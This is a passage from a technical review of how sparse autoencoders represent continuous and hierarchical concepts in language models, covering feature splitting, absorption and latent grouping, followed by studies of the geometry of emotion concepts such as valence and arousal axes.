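Then if the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with a small error, those $k$ latents alone also do so, with an error at most a constant times as large. The similarity condition stops the SAE from achieving the same reconstruction with other latents.

The theorem shows that capture is possible, but gives little reason to expect it in practice. It limits the similarity between any two latents in the dictionary to 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a shape that spans three dimensions. A single pair of near-duplicates, such as those in Gemma Scope, breaks this limit, and so does a dictionary that tiles the circle with eight latents. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains. It also allows negative strengths, which most SAEs do not, and without them a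 circle around zero needs at least three latents.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Good reconstruction is compatible with three arrangements, which Bhalla and colleagues call regimes. A circle shows the difference:

| Regime | Latents for the circle | What happens as a point moves around |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | As few as its dimensions allow | The same latents stay in use and their strengths change |
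| Shattering | Many, each for a small arc | One latent switches off and the next switches on |
| Dilution | Many, with overlapping arcs | Several are active at once, and the set changes gradually |

Shattering is the purest form of tiling, and in principle it is easy to recognise because latents for different arcs are almost never active together. Under capture, the latents are consistently active together. Dilution mixes the two patterns. Some latents on the same manifold are active together and others almost never are, so dilution is the hardest of the three to sort out afterwards.

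Shattering resembles the way place cells in an animal's hippocampus represent a room. Each cell fires in one part of the room, and the set of active cells indicates where the animal is. Researchers can see that the room is continuous even though separate cells respond to its parts, but for an emotion they have only the latents to go on.

### A benchmark with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations with known contents to find out which regime an SAE ends up in. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million sums of points from these manifolds, and tested them on a million more sums of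 four points each. They varied the number of latents active at once from 3 to 25.

Their main score is similar to the usual measure of variance explained. For each manifold, they chose the $n$ latents whose directions best fitted its points and kept only the strengths the SAE had given those latents. They then compared the resulting reconstruction $\hat m$ with the true contribution $m$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m-\hat m\|^2}{\sum \|m-\bar m\|^2},$$

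where $\bar m$ is the average contribution. A score near 1 when $n$ equals the number of dimensions means that the SAE has captured the manifold compactly. They also measured how much of the manifold each latent responded to.

The regime depended on how many latents could be active. With very few, the SAE tiled the manifolds, and manifolds often shared latents. Between about 8 and 16, the latents formed the clearest groups, one for each manifold. Higher limits led to dilution, where the extra latents covered the same regions again.

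The best range roughly matches a count of the dimensions involved. The eight shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so describing four of them takes 10 or 11 numbers. With a smaller limit, the SAE can't give every manifold a full set of coordinates, and with a larger one it has more latents than it needs. A researcher working on a real model doesn't know how many manifolds a text involves or how many dimensions they span, and so has no obvious way to choose the right limit.

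A shortage of latents can't explain the failures. All 48 manifolds together span 126 dimensions, so even with two latents for each dimension they would need only 252 of the 512. Bhalla and colleagues also made the benchmark easier by rescaling every manifold to the same typical size, which nobody does for the concepts in a language model. Without rescaling, they note, the SAE would have used its capacity on the large manifolds and treated the small ones as noise.

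Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 128 artificial features, half of them single directions and half curved manifolds. They allowed a TopK SAE as many latents per feature as the feature had dimensions, and these latents explained on average only about 53% of the variance in the feature's contribution. Dictionaries built from small groups of directions reached 93 to 97% on the same data. The SAE could use negative strengths, so a restriction to positive strengths did not cause its lower score.

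### Tests on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 activations from Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of ordinary text. They used five common designs: the standard penalty on strengths, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent), TopK, BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit across a batch of tokens rather than to each one) and Matryoshka (which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one). The dictionaries had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and the analysis covered only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

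They tested these SAEs on their template sentences, adding places and years to the subjects mentioned earlier, and on texts that varied in formality, length or political bias. Of these, political bias is the closest to a value-laden concept. The political bias examples came from a synthetic dataset that GPT-5 had expanded, so they may vary more smoothly than ordinary political writing does.

None of this led to compact capture. Reconstruction improved as more latents were allowed for a manifold, and levelled off only when their number was well above the number of dimensions the manifold spans. The paper describes dilution as often involving about ten times as many latents as dimensions. Needing two latents per dimension, one for each sign, could explain only a factor of two. However, the published curve averages over manifolds and SAE designs, so some concepts may be captured more compactly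 than others.

Individual latents did respond to particular regions of the temperature curve. In the examples that accompany Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and another labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone who saw only these two latents could reasonably think that the model has separate concepts of cold and hot weather, and would miss the 150 temperatures that run smoothly from one to the other.

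### Tuning curves for years

Neuroscientists describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it responds as some property of the stimulus changes. A neuron in the visual system might respond most to lines at 40° and less to lines at 30° or 50°. Bhalla and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for the ten most relevant latents in each SAE, using sentences that each mentioned one of 199 years.

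Many latents had smooth, overlapping curves, which fits tiling. But most SAEs also had some latents for the last digit of the year and others for the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 would be active for 1967, 1977 and 1987, and a latent for the 1980s would separate 1987 from the other two.

Ten latents for digits and twenty for decades can together identify 199 years, while a separate latent for every year would take 199. This differs somewhat from having one latent for each stretch of a curve. The digit latents may also fit the shape of the manifold, since Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix. If each turn of the helix takes ten years, a direction perpendicular to its axis picks out the same digit on every turn. However, the last digit comes from how people write years, and sharing it doesn't make two events ten years apart alike in any other way. The dictionary therefore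 represents both time and spelling, and neither kind of latent alone gives the position in time.

Value-laden concepts could have a similar mixture. If an SAE has one latent for angry words in capitals and another for anger at officials, each may respond reliably to that kind of text, but neither measures how angry the writer is.

### Different SAEs, different cuts

If the boundaries between latents came from the model, different SAEs should produce the same ones. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents from different SAEs matched poorly, both in their directions and in their patterns of activity on random text. But the SAEs agreed closely when compared only on points from one manifold. They had divided the manifold differently while preserving its shape.

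An SAE's design affects how it divides a continuous concept. For days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point in the surrounding space by its most active latent. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, into wedges, while SAEs with the standard penalty divided it into regions better described by straight boundaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every type of SAE has a built-in assumption about how models encode concepts, and that this assumption affects which concepts it can detect.

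The latents did tend to respond to one day each, but an SAE could produce seven such latents either from seven separate units or from a continuous loop on which most texts lie near the middle of a day. An SAE's latents don't always depend so much on its design. In two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in small SAEs reappeared in every larger one. Stable latents are still only weak evidence of separate units, because similar training on the same uneven sample of texts could keep placing latents where the texts are most common.

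A concept can also be described with typical examples instead of directions, much as Gärdenfors's theory assigns each shade to the nearest typical colour. Bhalla and colleagues show that this doesn't avoid the problem when activations are sums. A dictionary of typical points ends up containing combinations, such as anger on a Tuesday and fear on a Friday, rather than anger by itself. Mixing these points doesn't isolate anger either, because every mixture still includes some contribution from the day. Directions are better in this respect because the latents for the emotion can be added up separately from those for the day.

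### What survives in the reconstruction

An SAE that reconstructs activations well still preserves the geometry of continuous concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe current SAEs as representing manifolds in diluted form, not as failing to capture them. When they rebuilt Llama's activations from a growing number of latents, each latent supplied a small, nearly straight piece of the manifold, and the pieces gradually covered the whole shape. For days and colours, projecting the activations onto the space spanned by as few as three well-chosen latents was enough to show the continuous arrangement. Using the latents' activation strengths as coordinates worked less well.

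However, the reconstruction has to be good for the concept being studied, not just on average. A researcher interested in cruelty should therefore measure the reconstruction error on texts about cruelty.

If the autoencoder reconstructs activations between two latents well, the mistake is reading the latents one at a time. Suppose a group of harmful attitudes lies on a circle of radius 1 with eight evenly spaced latents, and two neighbours are labelled "contempt" and "cruelty". The activation for a text halfway between them is as far from zero as one for a typical text of either kind. Yet each latent has a strength of only 0.54, so someone looking at the cruelty latent alone would conclude that cruelty is about half present. A finer dictionary doesn't help, since with 24 latents the strength would be 0.50. Only the two latents together show that the activation is at full strength and lies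 between the labels.

Fel and colleagues go further and call the multiplicity of latents an artefact of the SAE. Their example is a family of units in Inception-v1 that detect curved lines in images. Each SAE latent for this family responds to a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single group of 16 directions covers the full 360°. But the network's own neurons also respond to separate ranges of orientation, with wider gaps between them, and nobody trained those neurons to be an interpretable dictionary. The SAE therefore isn't the only source of local units, but it does determine how many latents there are and where each one's range begins and ends.

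## When a feature splits, has a new concept been found?

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic noticed that when they trained a larger sparse autoencoder, several narrower latents often replaced a single one, which they called feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes one of their examples. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and ASCII characters (plain text) in base64. The Anthropic researchers suggested that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of a much larger set of features that the model really has.

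A larger dictionary can split a latent without finding new concepts. When a latent for anger splits, the larger dictionary has found new concepts only if the model has separate units for kinds of anger, such as indignation and jealous rage. The latent could also split because the model represents anger on a continuum, which a larger dictionary divides more finely. Or a narrow latent, such as one for road rage, could take over some of the general latent's cases, so that the general latent no longer activates on them. Researchers call this absorption.

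The usual definition doesn't help to choose between these explanations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) writes $\theta$ for the range of cases that activate a broad latent, and says that it splits when

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \theta_2 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r,$$

where the narrower ranges $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ hardly overlap. Breeds of dog fit this definition, and so do ten-degree bands of temperature.

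### Why general latents disappear

Suppose a model represents a hierarchy by adding one direction to its activations whenever a text mentions a dog, and a second, perpendicular direction when the dog is a labrador. The sparsity penalty can still favor latents that don't match these two directions. If both directions have length 1, their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$. Reconstructing a labrador text from separate "dog" and "labrador" latents incurs a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 1.41. The dog latent can then be inactive for labradors.

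Dorrell proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active, so a latent for labradors can't coexist with a latent for all dogs. Training can remove the conflict by replacing the dog latent with one for each breed, or by keeping a dog latent that covers only dogs that no breed latent covers. The second outcome, absorption, is therefore a form of splitting in which one of the new categories contains whatever the others leave out.

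A dictionary with latents for indignation and jealous rage but none for anger is poor evidence that the model lacks a general concept of anger, because the sparsity penalty would tend to remove the general latent even if the model had that concept.

The proof concerns an ideal dictionary with the standard penalty, but at least one real SAE seems to behave as it predicts. Dorrell examined 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2. None of the 14 million pairs violated the proof's condition on ordinary English web text, but some did on French Wikipedia. A latent for French loan words, rare in English, was active so often in the French text that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The dictionary avoids hierarchies only in the kind of text it was trained on, so its categories partly reflect that text.

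### A latent with holes

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied naming the first letter of a word, a task where the right answer is always clear. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model can spell that word.

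A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the main latent's to the "starts with S" direction found by a probe, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing it affected the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first took out its component along the S direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the "short" latent had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

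Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with both size and sparsity. It also notes that these rates come from comparing latents with the directions that trained probes find, not with the model's own units.

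Feature absorption matters little for spelling but a lot for value-laden concepts. If a cruelty latent doesn't activate on a story about hazing, a hazing latent may have absorbed the case, or the model may not represent hazing as cruel. A probe trained on people's labels can't determine which explanation is right on its own, because people also disagree about whether hazing is cruel.

Some splits do no harm. Another SAE had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with an uppercase "L", and both were easy to recognise. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. A jump in the F1 score when a latent is added suggests that the latents share a concept. Two latents that each covered half of a continuum would produce the same jump, so the test doesn't show why a feature split.

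### Splitting without end

With enough latents, splitting can continue until every activation has its own latent. Dorrell shows that this is always one of the best possible solutions, though a much smaller dictionary may do equally well. How small it can be depends on how many rays from a central point are needed to pass through all the data. When Dorrell gave a dictionary of 30 latents cross-shaped data, only four latents became active, one for each arm. No finite number of rays can cover a circle around the central point, so each extra latent still lowers the penalty slightly.

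One could train larger and larger dictionaries and see whether the splitting stops. If all angry texts lay on three rays, a fourth anger latent would be redundant, so an end to the splitting would be good evidence of separate kinds. Continued splitting would be weak evidence either way, because real texts are about several things at once. Angry texts about traffic lie on a different ray from angry texts about taxes, and a large dictionary can keep adding latents for such combinations even if the model has a single unit for anger.

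### No final list of units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes two experiments that count against the idea that a large enough dictionary would contain all of the model's true features and only basic ones. One is SAE stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents can only replace similar ones that the smaller SAE already has. Others improve its performance, so the smaller SAE must have missed something.

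The other experiment trains a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the first. Latents from a large SAE were often combinations of latents like those in a smaller one. Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and the latents in large ones are often not basic units. Leask recommends either looking for basic units by other methods or choosing an SAE size to suit the task.

Latents that improve a smaller SAE when added to it are called "novel", but they may not represent new concepts. For example, if eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle and only one can be active at a time, a point halfway between two neighboring latents has a reconstruction error of about 15%. Adding a latent that points straight at it removes the error, so the latent counts as novel even though it only divides the circle more finely.

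One response is to make the dictionary keep its general latents. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activations on their own. In the smaller version that Bhalla and colleagues trained, these contain the first 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and all 32,768 latents. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an example of the problem this should prevent, in which a latent for female names doesn't activate on "Lily" because another latent covers that name. If the smallest dictionary has no latent for "Lily", its general latent must activate on the name, or the reconstruction will be worse.

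Nesting seems to worsen reconstruction only slightly. With 64 latents active, the Matryoshka SAE explained 84.7% of the variance, compared with 85.8% for an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE. But nesting also imposes a hierarchy, and the researcher chooses the sizes of its levels. On a continuum of temperatures, it would presumably produce broad latents for hot and cold with narrower ones inside them, which would look like a hierarchy of kinds. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty for choosing different latents for similar activations. It attributes both splitting and absorption to the usual penalty being computed separately for each activation.

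### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should produce different results when researchers retrain the SAE, look for texts that fall between the latents, and check which latents are active together.

| Cause of the split | After retraining from a new random start | Ordinary texts between the latents | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate kinds | The same boundaries return | Few | Rare, if the kinds exclude each other |
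| A continuum cut more finely | The boundaries move | Many | Neighbours overlap, distant latents don't |
| Absorption | Different cases may go missing | Depends on the concept | The general latent is silent where the specific one is active |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Bhalla and colleagues found that feature boundaries moved between SAEs of different designs, but different designs could disagree for other reasons. Retraining a single design several times would be a cleaner test, though boundaries that stay the same across runs may only reflect uneven data.

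The most direct test is to look for texts that fall between the latents, but this requires texts that nobody selected as clear examples. The test should also examine the model's activations, because an SAE that allows very few latents to be active at once may assign a borderline text entirely to one of them. The latents would then show a gap that the activations don't have.

Co-activation is the easiest evidence to misread. Dorrell's result implies that training pushes related latents to exclude each other, whether or not the model's own concepts do. So if the indignation and jealous-rage latents are never active together, that is weak evidence that people in the model's texts are never both indignant and jealous.

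### Finding the pieces of one concept

These tests assume that we already know which latents came from the same concept. In a dictionary of 33,000 latents we usually don't, so Bhalla and colleagues use co-activation to find the groups. For each text they record only whether latent $i$ is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$), and they fit a model that physicists developed for magnets, the Ising model:

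$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how common latent $i$ is. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together or exclude each other, after adjusting for all the other latents. If latent $j$ switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that latent $i$ is on increase or decrease by a factor of $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.25 therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a coupling of −0.25 divides them by the same factor.

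Controlling for the other latents matters, since many latents are active together only because of a shared topic. For example, latents for anger and for capital letters may both be common in online arguments. If a latent for online arguments accounts for this overlap, the coupling between the other two can be close to zero.

Couplings are positive within a group of latents that captures a manifold, and negative when the SAE has shattered the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then check that each group's activity has only a few main dimensions.

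Grouping latents that point in similar directions is simpler, and Engels and colleagues found the rings of days and months this way, but it can miss latents that share a manifold and point in different directions. For example, if four latents capture a circle, each is perpendicular to two of the others and opposite to the third. The method can also group separate features that have similar directions, as in the earlier case of irritation and anger.

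Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for days, colours and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, while similarity between the latents' directions and correlation between their strengths did not. However, nine latents are a small test, and a much simpler measure, how often one latent is on when another is, also worked well.

In a BatchTopK SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, the Ising method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the size of a measurement error. The political-bias group is the most relevant to value-laden concepts, because someone reading its latents one at a time could take them for separate political categories.

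The method shows that certain latents belong together, but not that they lie on a continuum. Latents for dog breeds, for example, would also strongly exclude each other and could form a group. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to plot the activations and see whether they fill the space between the latents. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution". Its main weakness is dilution, where positive and negative couplings mix and the groups blur.

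### Dictionaries of subspaces

Instead of reassembling the pieces afterwards, one can build a dictionary whose units have several dimensions from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin by proving how badly single directions can do. Suppose that a feature fills a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and that at most $k$ latents may be active at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To approximate every point with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of directions needed is at least

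$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error.

For an error of 10% and one active latent, we can calculate how many directions are needed by comparing the area each direction covers with the total area. A circle needs 16 directions, an ordinary sphere at least 200, and a sphere in four dimensions at least 2,350. If latents can't have negative strength, these numbers double. The number needed grows exponentially with the feature's dimension, but if $d$ latents may be active at once, $d$ directions are enough.

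Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that the standard sparsity penalty favours the larger number. When $d$ perpendicular directions describe the feature perfectly, adding a diagonal one always lowers the loss. They conclude that training drives SAEs towards extreme splitting. The proof assumes that every activation has the same length and that the SAE finds the best possible strengths. When Michaud and colleagues let the lengths vary, their trained SAEs stopped tiling, so real SAEs may split much less than the proof suggests.

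An alternative, the subspace-aware SAE, sorts its latents into groups and keeps the groups with the greatest overall strength. Sparsity is counted by group, so every latent in an active group can be active. An added penalty shrinks unneeded dimensions within each group. In GPT-2, standard SAEs used 35 latents for days, months and years. One group of six directions in the subspace-aware SAE responded to all of these and to seasons.

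The average absorption rate on the first-letter task was also lower, at 4.6% compared with 11.4% for the best standard design trained with the same data and budget. The variance explained was almost the same (98.9% against 99.3%). In Mistral 7B the improvement was smaller, from 24.0% to 18.3%, although that comparison used an SAE trained by other researchers.

The new assumption is the group size, which Dalili and Mahdavi set at six for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral. A concept too large for its group must still split, and a group larger than its concept needs can also take in other concepts. Engels and colleagues had found separate clusters for days, months and years, and the new SAE put all of them into one group. That may show that the model has a single concept of time, or only that the group was large enough to hold all three. The penalty can remove an unused dimension, but it doesn't test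 whether the dimensions in use belong to the same concept. Dalili and Mahdavi also acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't show how a concept's values are arranged inside it.

Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers group directions into blocks. The overall length of a block's activation shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position inside the block shows which variety of the concept it is. A text halfway between contempt and cruelty could therefore register at full strength, at a position between the two, instead of as two half-strength latents.

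Fel and colleagues judged block sizes by how many bits it takes to describe an activation. With larger blocks, it takes fewer bits to state which units are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, whereas choosing 30 single latents out of 3,000 takes 239. But larger blocks also add coordinates to the description. In DINOv3, a vision model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks of any size above one gave shorter descriptions than single directions.

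They also gave each block up to 16 dimensions and measured how many it used by dividing the total variance of its activity by the variance along its main direction. The average levelled off at about three. So the typical unit in this model seems to have more than one dimension, and that doesn't depend much on the block size. This result doesn't show that the units are continuous, since four equally different breeds of dog would also take up three dimensions.

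The figure of three may not apply to emotions or moral concepts. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), Goodfire's researchers suggest that visual concepts may have few dimensions because images show a three-dimensional world, and they doubt that blocks will suit every domain. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks also worked well in models that control robots, yielding features for language and for progress through a task. Neither paper's experiments covered value-laden concepts.

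### Dictionary size and the number of emotions

Dictionary size, like the number of dimensions of emotion, depends largely on how fine a distinction the researcher wants to keep. Changing the rule for when to stop counting dimensions of emotion turned 3 into 16 for the same ratings. A higher sparsity penalty acts as a stricter stopping rule, because activations close enough to the centre of the data can then be represented without any latent.

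However, the longer list of 16 dimensions included the shorter one, so it kept valence. By contrast, a larger dictionary may lose the general latents of a smaller one unless it is designed to keep them, as a Matryoshka SAE is.

Counting latents is also different from counting linear dimensions. A flat circle has two linear dimensions but can supply any number of latents. A thousand latents for anger would therefore be much weaker evidence of variety than 27 dimensions of reported emotion. But viewers chose among words, which can act like latents, so the difference is smaller than it looks. If each word covers a short stretch of one continuum, the shares of viewers who choose each word can vary along many linear dimensions.

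Cowen and Keltner kept a dimension only if two halves of the audience agreed about it. The size of an SAE's dictionary isn't tested this way, since researchers set it before training and the SAE uses however many latents it is given. A closer equivalent to Cowen and Keltner's count of 27 dimensions would be the number of latents that reappear when two SAEs are trained on separate halves of the same text.

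## What shape do emotion concepts have in language models?

Most researchers studying the shape of emotion concepts collect texts that express known emotions, average a model's activations for each emotion, and map the averages, without using dictionaries. Nearly all of these maps have a main axis running from unpleasant to pleasant. Results for arousal and the number of dimensions are much less consistent. Because of how the researchers chose their texts, the maps provide almost no evidence about whether there are gaps between emotions.

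### A map of 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues built their 171 emotion vectors from 205,200 stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics. The topics were the same for every emotion so that the vector for grief, for example, would not simply pick up funerals. Claude was told to convey the emotion through behaviour, body language and circumstances, without using its name or synonyms. The researchers averaged each story's activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues.

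The vectors for similar emotions, such as sadness and grief, pointed in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness pointed in roughly opposite directions. The first principal component, the line along which the vectors differ most, accounted for 26% of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. Among the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and the second with rated arousal at 0.66. The arrangement changed little from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

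Claude's emotion vectors roughly reproduce the two axes of Russell's circumplex. These axes are prominent, since the two components together account for 41% of the variance, and each would account for only 0.6% if all 171 emotions were equally different. But they are still a poor summary of how the vectors differ, because they leave out the other 59%.

Little of that 59% is likely to be noise, because each average covers 1,200 stories. But some of it may have nothing to do with emotion, because Claude couldn't name the feeling and often used stock gestures instead. In the examples that Sofroniew and colleagues publish, two of the five surprised characters have a slack jaw. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, as does one of the five desperate ones, so a vector for nervousness may partly represent sweaty palms.

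"Arousal" may also be the wrong name for the second component. Its correlation with arousal ratings is 0.66, so those ratings account for 44% of its variation among the 45 emotions. Anger and playfulness are next to each other at its upper end, and both involve approaching someone or something. The component may therefore partly reflect the distinction between approach and avoidance, which Harmon-Jones and colleagues use to separate anger from fear. The study didn't compare the component with ratings of approach.

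### The same map in other models

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure with Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with no assistant training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, but they were new. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72, and the second accounted for 13.4% and correlated with arousal at 0.67. A model can therefore acquire this map from predicting text, before any assistant training.

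However, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depended on the layer and the list of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, arousal no longer matched the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The third component explained 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as the second, so a modest change in the list could easily reorder them.

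Arousal also depends on who writes the stories. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write a set of stories, and then had each model read both sets. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 for the stories by Apertus, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 for those by Gemma. Both models showed the difference, so it comes from the stories. (There were only nine stories for each emotion in each set, which makes these averages much noisier than Anthropic's.)

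The same study shows why a model may still represent valence when the first component of its emotion vectors doesn't track it. In Gemma-4-E4B, that component correlated strongly with valence in the early-middle layers, but the correlation then collapsed. The overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed across those layers, so valence was probably still present in the vectors but no longer the largest difference between them.

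Hollowell also tested whether the ten groups of emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues had found were stable. The grouping method, k-means, starts from random positions, so its results can differ between runs. Across 50 runs, the average agreement between two groupings was 0.69, where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. The cores of the joy, anger and fear groups were stable, while "infatuated", "embarrassed" and "bored" moved between groups. A continuum with some crowded regions would produce this pattern, but so would a set of real categories if there were more or fewer than ten of them.

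### How much the vocabulary explains

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find their map surprising, and expected that a simple word-embedding model might produce something similar. Hollowell checked this with Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. Averaging these over a story ignores word order, but the first component of the resulting emotion vectors still correlated with human valence at 0.48, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The second component correlated with arousal at only 0.18.

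Much of the map therefore follows from which words appear in the stories, as the theory of Karkada and colleagues would suggest if valence shapes word choice as the seasons do. A valence axis in a large model is weak evidence about how the model organises emotions in particular, because a bag of words has one too. Arousal is more interesting here because Gemma's layers seem to have to compute it from context, but the arousal result is less reliable.

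### A circle and a V from the same comments

Two other studies used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that people labelled using 27 emotion categories plus neutral. One study found that emotion concepts form a circle, and the other found that they form a V.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* found the circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen3. The paper used only comments with a single label, and subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama, a single component correlated with valence at 0.89, but none correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining several components to match the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Fitting several components to 27 ratings can succeed partly by chance, so other words are a better test. On 44,728 words with human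 ratings, the fitted axes had correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal.

On these axes the emotions form a rough ring around an average point. To measure how round it is, the authors divide the mean distance from the centre by the standard deviation of the distances:

$$C = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{SD}(r)}.$$

A perfect circle would have an infinite score. The models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. Points spread evenly over a filled disc of radius $R$ have a mean distance from the center of $2R/3$ and a standard deviation of $R/\sqrt{18}$, which gives a score of $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83. The larger Qwen model is thus no more ring-like than a filled disc, and the smaller one is only slightly more so. The difference matters because Engels and colleagues would count a ring as one feature but a filled disc as two. However, 27 points are too few to tell from these scores which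 shape the models have.

The V comes from *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026). Choi and Weber studied Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and later repeated the work with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart and used its accuracy as the distance between them. On the resulting map, neutral comments sit at the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other.

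To look for curvature, Choi and Weber compared the straight-line distance between emotions with the distance along a chain of close neighbours, which would be much longer if the emotions lay on a tightly curved surface. The ratio mostly ran from 1.0 to 1.8 in Gemma and from 0.8 to 1.4 in Mistral. They call the space "almost Euclidean". Accounting for curvature clearly helped only when they reduced the emotions to a single dimension.

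The circle and the V are probably two views of similar data. Choi and Weber's map includes neutral comments as a point, whereas the other study uses them as a baseline and leaves them off the map. The other study also chose its axes to match ratings. GoEmotions also has no category for calm or contentment, and Choi and Weber dropped relief, one of its few quiet pleasant emotions, because the models recognised it too rarely. Without such states, little remains to fill the bottom of a circle. Human ratings of emotion words form a V too, because people tend to rate strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words as more arousing. So the bend in the V gives little reason to think that the models represent emotions on a special curved surface.

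### Why one study finds 17 dimensions

Choi and Weber also report that the variance in their map is spread over many dimensions. They measure this with the participation ratio. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along component $i$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and 5 if five components share it equally. In Gemma, the ratio was about 17 for only 20 emotions. This is close to the maximum of 19, because 20 points can span at most 19 dimensions. In Claude, two components account for 26% and 15% of the variance, which limits the ratio to about 11 even though there are 171 emotions.

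The likely reason is that distance was measured by classifier accuracy, which can't exceed 100% and averaged over 90% at every layer in Gemma. Once a classifier can nearly always distinguish fear from nervousness, fear will appear almost as far from nervousness as from joy. When all the distances are nearly equal, the emotions form something close to a regular simplex, which has its variance spread evenly across dimensions regardless of how the activations are arranged.

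Cowen and Keltner's 27 dimensions and Han and Adolphs's three differ in much the same way. Accuracy reflects how many distinctions are reliable, while variance reflects how large they are. A monitor that must tell desperation from sadness needs the reliable distinctions, even if they account for little of the variance.

### Emotion words in English and Chinese

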